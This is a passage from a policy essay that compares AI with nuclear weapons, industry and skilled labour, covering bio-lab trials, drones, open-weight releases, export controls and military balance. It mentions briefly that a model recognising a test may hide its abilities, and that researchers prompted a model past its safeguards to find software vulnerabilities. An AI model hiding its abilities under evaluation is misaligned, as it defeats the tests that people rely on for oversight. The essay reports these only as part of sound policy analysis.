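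The smaller steps are more informative. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the study, which also included pipetting and measuring RNA, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI lowering the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

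The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often wrong about DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost confidence that it was helping them, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

More than nine in ten participants failed, with or without AI, although the organisers had supplied the building, equipment and materials. A terrorist would have to obtain all of these without attracting attention, and would still have to turn a tube of virus into a weapon. But the trial tested only beginners working alone. A trained biologist already has the manual skill that the participants lacked, and might gain more from a model that fills gaps in specialist knowledge.

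The models in the trial are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) placed both GPT-6.2 models at the High level for biology and chemistry, one step below Critical. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, High means that a model could give meaningful help to a novice with basic training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that results were slightly worse than before on the High-level tests and slightly better overall on the Critical ones. He doubts that the models belong at Critical but is not confident, partly because a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

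OpenAI's grade does not contradict the trial, because the two concern different models. Hong and colleagues also point out that models were already beating experts on written biology tests when they added so little in the laboratory. A developer's grade is a reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than a trial that observes people attempting the work.

The evidence in biology favours the comparison with human capital. The models helped as a knowledgeable adviser might by telephone, but the people they advised still needed practice, equipment and supplies. A repeat of the trial with the models of late 2026 could overturn this conclusion if beginners with AI completed the whole sequence several times as often as beginners without it. A model would then be supplying much of what now takes years of training. Laboratory robots that a model could operate without skilled staff would matter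 even more, because people would no longer need to do the physical work.

### Drones and other conventional weapons

In conventional warfare, the models closest to the weapon are often tiny. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the compute used to train it. It reports that Ukraine's army widely uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These run on the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer roughly a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. The paper also cites Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training models to identify radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

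"Nuclear Weapons, Industrial Capacity or Human Capital" argues that small models matter because they lower the cost of destroying expensive equipment. Suppose a drone costs $1,000, one drone in ten hits its target, and every hit destroys a $3 million tank. Each tank then costs the attacker $10,000 to destroy. If a small targeting model raises the hit rate to four in ten, the cost falls to $2,500. These figures are invented, but in general N drones with a hit rate of p destroy N × p targets. An army that quadruples its hit rate therefore destroys as many targets as one that quadruples its production of drones, though an army with no drones gains nothing from the model.

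This makes AI part of an industrial process, as Tabarrok describes it. Besides the model, the process needs drones, explosives, radio links, trained crews and thousands of labelled pictures of the right targets. Gupta and Reddie apply a similar test when they define AI weaponisation. They don't count a crop-monitoring model as a weapon if it would need substantial retraining to find military targets, but they do if it needs only a small change.

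The Ukrainian example is the better evidence because it concerns equipment in use. Zhousidun shows that somebody was preparing to train a targeting model, but not that any missile carries one. Neither example shows how much a model improves the hit rate.

Gupta and Reddie extend the argument too far when they include cyber operations among the capabilities that specialised systems can provide on less restricted hardware. Recognising a radar mast is a narrow task, and a small model can learn it from enough pictures. Finding an unplanned way through a protected network requires a long series of different decisions, and on Zero Energy even a large general model from earlier in 2026 could not do it. Gupta and Reddie also cite research in which a drug-discovery system, when used for the opposite purpose, proposed thousands of potentially lethal compounds. That is a better example of a specialised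 model with dangerous uses, although somebody would still have to make the compounds.

For conventional weapons, the evidence favours the industrial comparison. The comparison would be less convincing if a general model, given an ordinary commercial drone and a written description of a target, could perform as well as a system trained for that mission. An army would then still need the drones, but not the special dataset or the engineers who turn it into a product.

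### Which step is hard to repeat

One reader of Tabarrok's essay, who worked for an AI start-up, thought Tabarrok was trying to protect the wrong step. A few engineers at the start-up had built fairly effective scaffolding in a few months, so the reader thought a rival state could surely do the same. The hard part was making the chips and assembling them into a training cluster, which Aschenbrenner expected to cost something like $100 billion. On this view, training the model corresponds to enriching uranium, and building the scaffolding corresponds to the easier job of building a bomb around it. Anyone who stole the weights would skip the hard part, so governments would have to protect the weights as they protect fissile material.

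The Zero Energy results support this reader. When AISI replaced one general model with its successor, failure in every attempt became success in every completed run, without any secret military software. Another reader objected that a thief with little hardware could not do much with stolen weights. A lack of hardware would limit a state that wanted to run millions of copies, but a run costs $168, so it would hardly prevent a single intrusion.

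The reply fails for drones, because the small models that guide them don't need a $100 billion cluster. It also fits the biology trial poorly. The participants had free use of models that were very expensive to train, and nearly all still got stuck on the laboratory work.

Even in cyber attacks, the comparison with uranium holds only for a limited time. Enriching uranium is about as hard for a newcomer this year as it was last year, but the price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found open-weight models only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026. The need for an expensive model may therefore hold rivals back for less than a year.

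Whether that matters depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems. If they use each new model to find and fix their own weaknesses, last year's model may be of little use to an attacker, who will have to keep repeating the expensive stage. If most organisations are slow to make repairs, a cheap old model will be enough. AISI could test this by setting a year-old model against a network that a current model had helped to secure.

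## Whether to publish, sell or lock up model weights

Developers can publish a model's weights, sell access to the model, or limit access to a few approved users. People who disagree about which of these a government should allow often start by comparing AI to different things.

States do not publish bomb designs or let companies sell warheads. Someone who sees a frontier model as a weapon will therefore want developers to guard their weights and research secrets, and officials to decide who gets access.

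The history of industry suggests spreading the technology instead. According to Jeffrey Ding, countries gained most from new machinery by using it widely, and a country whose technology foreigners adopt can also set the standards they follow. An August 2026 industry letter (Microsoft, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Its backers expect American leadership to depend more on whether open models spread through every sector than on any single frontier model. Nvidia, which also published the letter, sells chips and so gains when more people run models.

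Universities publish most of their research and recruit abroad, while governments restrict a few courses and vet some applicants. The equivalent for AI would be to publish most models but hold back a few dangerous skills.

### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, the US Army tried to keep the atomic bomb secret by letting most workers know only their own part of the job, censoring letters and telling its Soviet ally nothing. Soviet spying defeated this effort, according to Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the bomb's development. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first test. When President Truman hinted at the new weapon to Stalin in July, Stalin already knew about the project. Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949,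 although American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date.

Even with the design in hand, the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb, and it spent much of that time finding uranium and building a reactor to make plutonium. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army, writing for the Modern War Institute, says that the ideas behind the bomb spread completely but the materials did not. Nuclear history therefore supports guarding scarce materials rather than relying on secrets.

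Someone who steals model weights gets the finished product, whereas Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union only a design for a bomb it still had to build. But a model loses much of its value within a year or two, far sooner than a bomb design, which stays useful for decades. If a developer could keep each new model secret for even twelve months, it would protect most of the model's value to a rival.

### How far open models trail closed ones

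Rivals don't need to steal model weights if they can soon build or download a similar model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Dotterrer puts the gap at three months. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer gap of eight months for one leading Chinese model, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

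| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Dotterrer | Open models with the frontier | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open models with closed ones | About 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open models with the frontier, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 with leading American models | About 8 |

The figures differ partly because the evaluators used different tests and models. None of them supports a plan that needs a lead of several years.

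Dotterrer also reports that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of a rival's compute could match the rival's present model in ln 5 / ln 3 years, or about 18 months, without buying another chip. By his figures, large American cloud companies spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts, yet the measured gap is less than nine months. Spending is only a rough guide to the compute behind any one model, but the shorter gap suggests that Chinese developers are also adding chips, making unusually good use of them, or learning from American models.

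The cost of using a model falls too. If the price of a given ability drops tenfold a year, as Patel estimates, work that costs $100 today will cost about $32 in six months. Dotterrer says frontier abilities reach consumer hardware within twelve months. Withholding a model therefore delays other people's access to what it can do, and the delay is shorter for a company with a data centre than for a person with a home computer.

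### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can copy some of a model's ability without seeing its weights. In a technique called distillation, the developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A company that sells access to its model therefore gives every customer some of the material needed to imitate it. Nothing comparable happens with nuclear technology, since a customer who buys electricity from a reactor learns nothing about making plutonium.

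Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Reuters reported the figure in late November in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from architectural changes. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejects the accusation against Chinese companies and argues that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States, according to the introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

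The same Reuters article contains the best evidence that locking up weights partly works. People familiar with the companies said that better safeguards against distillation had slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it also lost access to computers abroad, which an American rule of 19 November restricts. These accounts are anonymous and cover only two companies, and AI developers miss deadlines for many reasons.

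Moonshot also reportedly got round the safeguards by distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Safeguards against distillation work only if every company with a strong model adopts them, and each has customers it would rather not inconvenience.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

American officials tried a much more drastic form of exclusion in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Universities similarly teach chemistry widely but limit who may work with nerve agents.

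On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

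The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Officials had in effect taken the rule about showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague and applied it to a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users. Unlike a laboratory, which knows who its staff are, Anthropic did not know who most of its customers were.

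The official reason was national security, and the letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit.

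If those tests are right, an attacker could download for free everything the order withheld. But the company was testing its own product, and the government's letter contained nothing to check the results against.

Anthropic trained a new classifier and says that it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who gave a safety reason, that officials had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model, and an industrial one, that they wanted to strengthen American leadership in AI. DW reported that OpenAI was meanwhile facing a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

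### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, 15 days after Fable 5 came back. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

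Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within three days because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights, as Moonshot did on 27 July, lets other people supply the computers. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 terabytes. The file takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit a second. Running the model is harder. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights takes at least 12 of them. That excludes most individuals, but not an army, a medium-sized company or a criminal group with money.

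Daniel Francis, who runs an AI company that serves police forces, argued in Palladium magazine on 19 August that K3 had made American policy look futile. Francis (2026) says Moonshot gave away, without any monitoring, a model about as powerful as one that the American government had treated almost like a nuclear weapon. He puts the release a week after Fable 5's return, but it came at least eight days later than that.

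His more serious mistake concerns what K3 could do. The American government was worried about hacking, and The Decoder reports that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. The evidence is thin, because CAISI based its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks, and the estimate is more uncertain than those for other models. But on present evidence, K3 matched Fable 5 at building web pages and not at hacking, the ability that had led to the suspension.

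K3's weakness at hacking lends some support to the accusation of copying, according to The Decoder. American companies block many requests for exploits, so a developer that trained on their models' answers would collect few examples. But Moonshot may instead have put little effort into that skill.

The two cases differ most in whether the developer can fix a mistake after release. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off, add a safeguard and switch it on again. Moonshot cannot recall K3, and people who run it on their own machines can get round its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute describes the growing cyber ability of open models as an irreversible risk of misuse. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had already used DeepSeek's open model against organisations in 14 countries.

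### China starts to restrict weights

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, though the debate in Washington had mostly assumed that Chinese companies would keep giving away their best models. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), a model's core technology could need a licence if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it has two trillion or more parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold.

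AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing's proposed export controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American government did the opposite in June, when it restricted online access to a model whose weights had never left Anthropic. The Chinese approach is easier to enforce, because a company that sells only access can still block a user.

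The draft would also ban particular uses. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people discover vulnerabilities would need a licence, because defenders use it too.

The draft does not end open release. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, says officials also envisage automatic licences for open-source publication, though these depend on the final rules. The public consultation closed on 15 November. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, and an account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so for open release and overseas licensing.

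Some companies have become more cautious anyway. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Nobody can vet the users of a model once its weights are published, so the only version of the university's approach that can work for open weights is removing a skill before publication. This may not work well, because skill at hacking comes with general skill at programming, and users can train the model further to restore the removed skill.

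### Standards, armies and talent

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later served in the Trump administration, argued for openness in Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph*, apparently written in late 2024. Programmers worldwide use English words such as "if" and "return" because Americans created most of the languages and tools and gave many of them away. The Chinese army almost certainly uses some of that software. Ball considered this an American victory and expected open AI models to bring another. He did not claim to know whether AI would be more like a weapon or a programming language, and he accepted that frontier models might one day be too dangerous to publish.

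By July 2026 Ball worked for OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, and was warning that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". According to Francis, he also suggested that the administration might use regulation and legal uncertainty to discourage companies from adopting foreign open models. Models had improved enormously since his earlier essay, which was one of the conditions he had set for changing his mind. But he had also pointed out in that essay that closed developers would profit from a ban, and he now works for one.

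Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (August 2026) supports Ball's earlier position with figures. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the preceding year, and developers had built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Most governments, universities and small companies cannot train a frontier model, so they will adapt an open one. If American companies stop publishing model weights, those users will choose Chinese models.

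This argument assumes that people will stay with the model they start on. Programmers rarely abandon a language once millions of lines of code depend on it, but replacing one AI model with another can be much easier. Nvidia's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, recommends open models because they let customers avoid being tied to one supplier. If customers can switch that freely, the country that supplied the weights has little hold over them either. Figures on how many organisations change models, and at what cost, would be better evidence than download counts. And if other Chinese developers follow Alibaba, American restrictions would leave less of the field to China than Just Security warns.

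CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) argues that the Pentagon would gain from a wide choice of open models. More suppliers could compete for its contracts, and it could run models on its own secure machines, adapt them to unusual jobs and hire a different company to maintain them later. The US Army already pays for this last advantage when it buys hardware. For a new assault aircraft, it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder did not fully meet its requirements for access to technical data.

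The Pentagon could get most of these gains by having the weights itself, even if they were not published. It could in principle buy them under contract, as it buys aircraft data, though CSIS doubts that closed developers would agree. Only the gains from outside researchers and new competitors require publication. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and asks for the savings to be measured.

CSIS also asks whether restricting open models would be more like restricting nuclear exports or like the Cold War controls on encryption. Encryption is closer to AI in one way, since it is software that anybody can copy. The American government lost control of it as computers became cheap and researchers published their methods, and online banking now depends on it. Its history is good evidence that controls on software fail. But because encryption mostly protects people, it is much weaker evidence that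 such a failure would be harmless for software that also helps attackers.

It also left a legal obstacle, a federal appeals court's 2000 ruling that the source code of encryption programs is protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether model weights are speech too, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

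Just Security would measure American strength partly by whether the best engineers still want to work in the United States. Dotterrer reports that the share of top AI researchers at American institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. An order that bars foreign researchers from using their own employer's model, even for 19 days, gives them a reason to work elsewhere.

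### What the two sides disagree about

Francis draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. He accepts that Chinese open models are good and spreading. Training and research can account for more than half of a leading developer's compute costs, and a company that runs somebody else's open model avoids them. He fears that this will lead American developers to stop investing. He proposes that the government subsidise the most capable models and keep them for itself and its partners, while the public gets weaker versions.

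Francis and Just Security disagree mainly about how much a lead matters. Francis expects AI systems to begin improving their successors faster than human researchers could, in which case the first country to reach that point might stay ahead permanently, and a four-month lead could be decisive. Just Security treats AI as another field in which countries gain from wide use, so a four-month lead hardly matters. Better measurements of the present gap would not settle this, because they disagree about whether the value of AI is gradual or all-or-nothing.

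Other parts of the dispute are about facts. Evaluators can find out whether K3 is as good at hacking as Fable 5 by giving it more than 41 tasks. Answers from American models are now harder to get, so Moonshot's next model will give some indication of how much the company relied on them, although the chip rules will make the result harder to interpret. Francis concedes that customers may keep paying for American models, and the companies' accounts will show whether they do.

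*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release instead of a choice between publishing and withholding, with more openness for models that have passed stricter safety tests. A simpler rule would delay publication by as long as open models lag behind the frontier. If that lag is six months, a developer that publishes its weights six months after launch gives attackers roughly what they could get elsewhere, and defenders have had that time to repair their software with the new model. The rule fails if one capable developer publishes at once. It also needs a separate lag for each danger, since K3 was level with the frontier in one kind of programming but well behind it in hacking.

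## What each comparison predicts about military power

A lead of a few months in AI matters to an army only if it can use that time to do something its rivals cannot undo. Many people who compare AI with nuclear weapons think an army could do this. Those who compare AI with industrial capacity expect armies to gain slowly, as the whole economy learns to use it. If AI is more like skilled labour, its effect on military power depends on how well it can replace the people who plan, fight and give orders.

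### A lead of months

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a decisive advantage looks like. Iraq's army was the world's fourth-largest and had plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, night sights and stealth aircraft.

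He then supposes that superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the gap in the Gulf War.

By the same arithmetic, three months would be worth about two and a half years, and armies often fight well with equipment older than that. A few months could therefore be decisive only with a burst of much faster progress. Aschenbrenner expects one when AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thinks the first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces through hacking alone.

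Aschenbrenner expects a leader in superintelligence to overcome even nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

### Why nuclear retaliation would probably survive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND and Perry World House, 2025). He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To change that, an attacker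 would need either a first strike that destroyed practically every weapon or a nearly perfect defence.

Suppose a state has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, it rises to 82 per cent, which leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one weapon survives and can destroy a city. These figures are invented, and a real attacker would not know its true odds. Fearon stresses that nobody can rehearse such an attack, which depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and that the defender can make it harder by adding decoys.

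The attempts would not be fully independent, because a hacker who disabled the command system might stop every weapon at once. Fearon proposes keeping these systems strictly separate from outside networks. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger says that AI would have no reliable way across such a gap. Crossing one is still possible, since the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges whose controls had no internet connection. But Fearon points out that an attack on communications would probably do only temporary damage, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

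A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a state could still smuggle a bomb into a port or use a weapon like Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he says nuclear weapons might then be a fairly minor worry.

Submarines may be less safe than this suggests. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written by four OpenAI staff, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. The field would then have made a century's progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. One possible route to better sensing is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors more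 practical at sea. AI shows some promise in the search for one, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that America could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal. Moving submarines would be much quicker than designing a new one. An attacker would also need years to build detectors and spread them across the oceans. The submarine example is therefore a good reason to worry about nuclear deterrence over the coming decades, but it gives little support to the claim about months.

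Leaders might believe in a decisive advantage even if it didn't exist. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, both warn that a state might attack because it feared a rival would soon be safe from retaliation. Pruet and colleagues describe the choice facing a state that is permanently behind. In a simple version of that choice, p is the state's estimate of the chance that the rival will dominate it, L is its loss if that happens, q is the chance that an attack would prevent it, and W is its loss from the war. Attacking looks better than waiting only if p × q × L is greater than W.

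If AI brings gradual gains, p and L are both small and the state waits. If the state expects a sudden leap, p and L may be large enough to justify a war. Fearon's argument lowers p, while Aschenbrenner's raises p for any Chinese official who believes it. Aschenbrenner wants America to keep a healthy lead so that it can slow down for safety, but China could see that lead as a reason to attack.

### Winning a war and getting what one wants

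The United States drove the Taliban from power in 2001 and defeated the Iraqi army in 2003. It could not impose the government it wanted in either country, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Weisiger says a shortage of military capacity did not cause these failures. Most wars are limited, meaning a government commits only part of its strength because the aim isn't worth more, and better weapons don't make the aim more valuable.

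However, an occupier with an army of robots would lose fewer soldiers, so its voters might tolerate the occupation for longer. Some of the security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would make war politically easier in this way. Weisiger also expects resistance to harden, because people who suspect the occupier of using AI propaganda will distrust even its honest messages. Neither effect has yet been large enough to measure, but both concern wars that a nuclear balance does not prevent.

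### How armies adopted electricity

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies Jeffrey Ding's theory of national power, which rests on the spread of technology, to armed forces. Ding and Allan Dafoe call the effect of a general-purpose technology on armed forces a general-purpose military transformation. In such a transformation, the technology improves many military activities instead of producing one great weapon, it raises the productivity of the industry that supplies the army, and its largest effects take decades. They expect armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology to benefit most.

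Their main case is electricity, which became widely useful after practical generators appeared in the 1870s. The French used searchlights during the siege of Paris in the Franco-Prussian War. Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. By 1914, about half of Britain's battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central position. During the First World War, British codebreakers read German messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war.

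People at the time expected something more dramatic. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, predicted many uses of electricity correctly but wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Electricity also changed the factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Electricity wasn't the only reason for that output, because the government also spent enormous sums and brought new workers into the factories. Ding and Dafoe mention that two economic historians have questioned whether electrification raised productivity as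 much as people usually suppose.

They use these dates to show how slowly armed forces adopted electrical equipment:

| Equipment | First military version | First use in war | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval radio | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | British network, 1914 |
| Aircraft radio | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | German air force, 1938 |
| Electrically fired naval guns | British navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half of Britain's battle fleet, 1914 |
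| Electrically powered miniguns | 1950s | Vietnam War, 1960s | Vietnam War, 1960s |

The last row exaggerates the delay. The minigun was a new weapon, so its history is weak evidence of how slowly armies adopted an old idea. The first row is better evidence. Naval radio took 26 years to go from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory demonstration of radio waves in 1888 to a rough worldwide network.

Much of the delay came from people. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because captains were used to running their own ships and did not want orders from the shore. Fiske complained in 1896 that sailors who became good electricians left for civilian jobs. Britain eventually created a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers in 1942, and it had 158,000 members by May 1945.

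Russia's army suffered in the First World War because it had little electrical industry behind it. In August 1914 the Germans destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg and took about 100,000 prisoners. One of the two Russian armies in the campaign had only 25 telephones, and the Germans were reading Russian marching orders sent by radio. Russia depended on foreign suppliers for important electrical parts and could not replace them when the war cut off imports. The army had tried hard to avoid this by training scientists and buying more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. It made excellent electric mines, but this skill did not spread to the rest of its electrical technology.

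Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia struggled with electricity simply because it was poor and badly organised. Submarines had few civilian uses and did not need a broad industry. Russia's best boats were comparable with foreign ones, so they conclude that general backwardness cannot be the explanation. The test is useful but rough, since Britain had several times as many submarines as Russia.

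Germany is a harder case for their theory. It had a larger electrical industry than Britain in 1914 but lost the contest over naval codes, partly through bad luck. The Russians recovered a codebook from a German cruiser that had run aground and gave the British a copy. A strong industry evidently helps a military but does not guarantee that it wins a particular contest.

### What electricity suggests about AI

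Ding and Dafoe date the present wave of AI from the early 2010s. If it follows the same timetable as electricity, its main military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. They expect most of the benefit to come from logistics, communications, intelligence and factories, and less from autonomous weapons. They also doubt some scholars' prediction that commercial AI will let weaker armies catch up quickly, because an army that downloads a model still needs thousands of engineers who can adapt it to military work.

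They wrote this in 2021, before ChatGPT, and acknowledged that adoption might now be faster. Their timetable looks plausible for supply depots and shipyards. It fits hacking badly, since the UK AI Security Institute found in tests that GPT-6 Astra could take over a well-protected simulated network with ordinary tools. Unlike electricity, AI may also do some of the engineering that its adoption requires, such as helping to redesign factories. The delay would then shrink as models improved.

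Pruet and colleagues also rely mainly on the industrial comparison. They say that general technologies and long-run economic change have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Their main example is the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude. It let European navies reach coasts that had been safe from them. They describe it as a commercial invention, though Parliament had offered a prize in 1714 for a method of finding longitude, seven years after the Royal Navy lost four ships off Scilly.

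They are most interested in compute. They ask whether a country with ten times its rival's compute would make scientific discoveries decisively faster, and say that nobody knows. They propose measuring how much AI work of a given quality a country's computers can do, and how quickly the government could redirect them in an emergency. American planners wanted to know something close to the second measure about car factories in 1942.

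They do compare the present with the early Cold War, because governments then had to rethink security while several powerful technologies were changing at once. The comparison doesn't depend on AI resembling a bomb. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it. His view agrees with Ding and Dafoe's, and it is more persuasive coming from him than from OpenAI, which would like governments to buy its models and ask its advice.

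### AI commanders

Armies have always depended on the skill of their officers, but Weisiger thinks there are limits to what brilliant AI strategists could add, because a competent enemy tries to be unpredictable. Suppose a defender can block two of five roads and picks them at random. An attacker that cannot see where the troops went will meet them 40 per cent of the time, however intelligent it is, so better sensors would help it more than better reasoning.

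Germany's attack on France in 1940, though famous as a triumph of planning, was a gamble. Weisiger points out that the Allies could have cut off the German columns in the Ardennes if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might have identified the same plan as the best one available, but the plan would still have been risky.

Better planning matters more when the other side's moves can be predicted. Pruet and colleagues describe traps that a planner can see only by looking several decisions ahead, for instance in how an army rearranges its supplies. A staff that can plan eight steps ahead can set a trap that closes at the seventh, and a rival that can plan only five will walk into it. A small improvement in planning could therefore produce a sudden advantage, though this argument is theoretical and so far has no battlefield example.

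Even a brilliant commander would need a steady supply of equipment. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets, and both lose drones in great numbers. Weisiger expects the rate of resupply to limit an army run by AI. An economy with ten times the workers and no new factories would face the same shortage of equipment.

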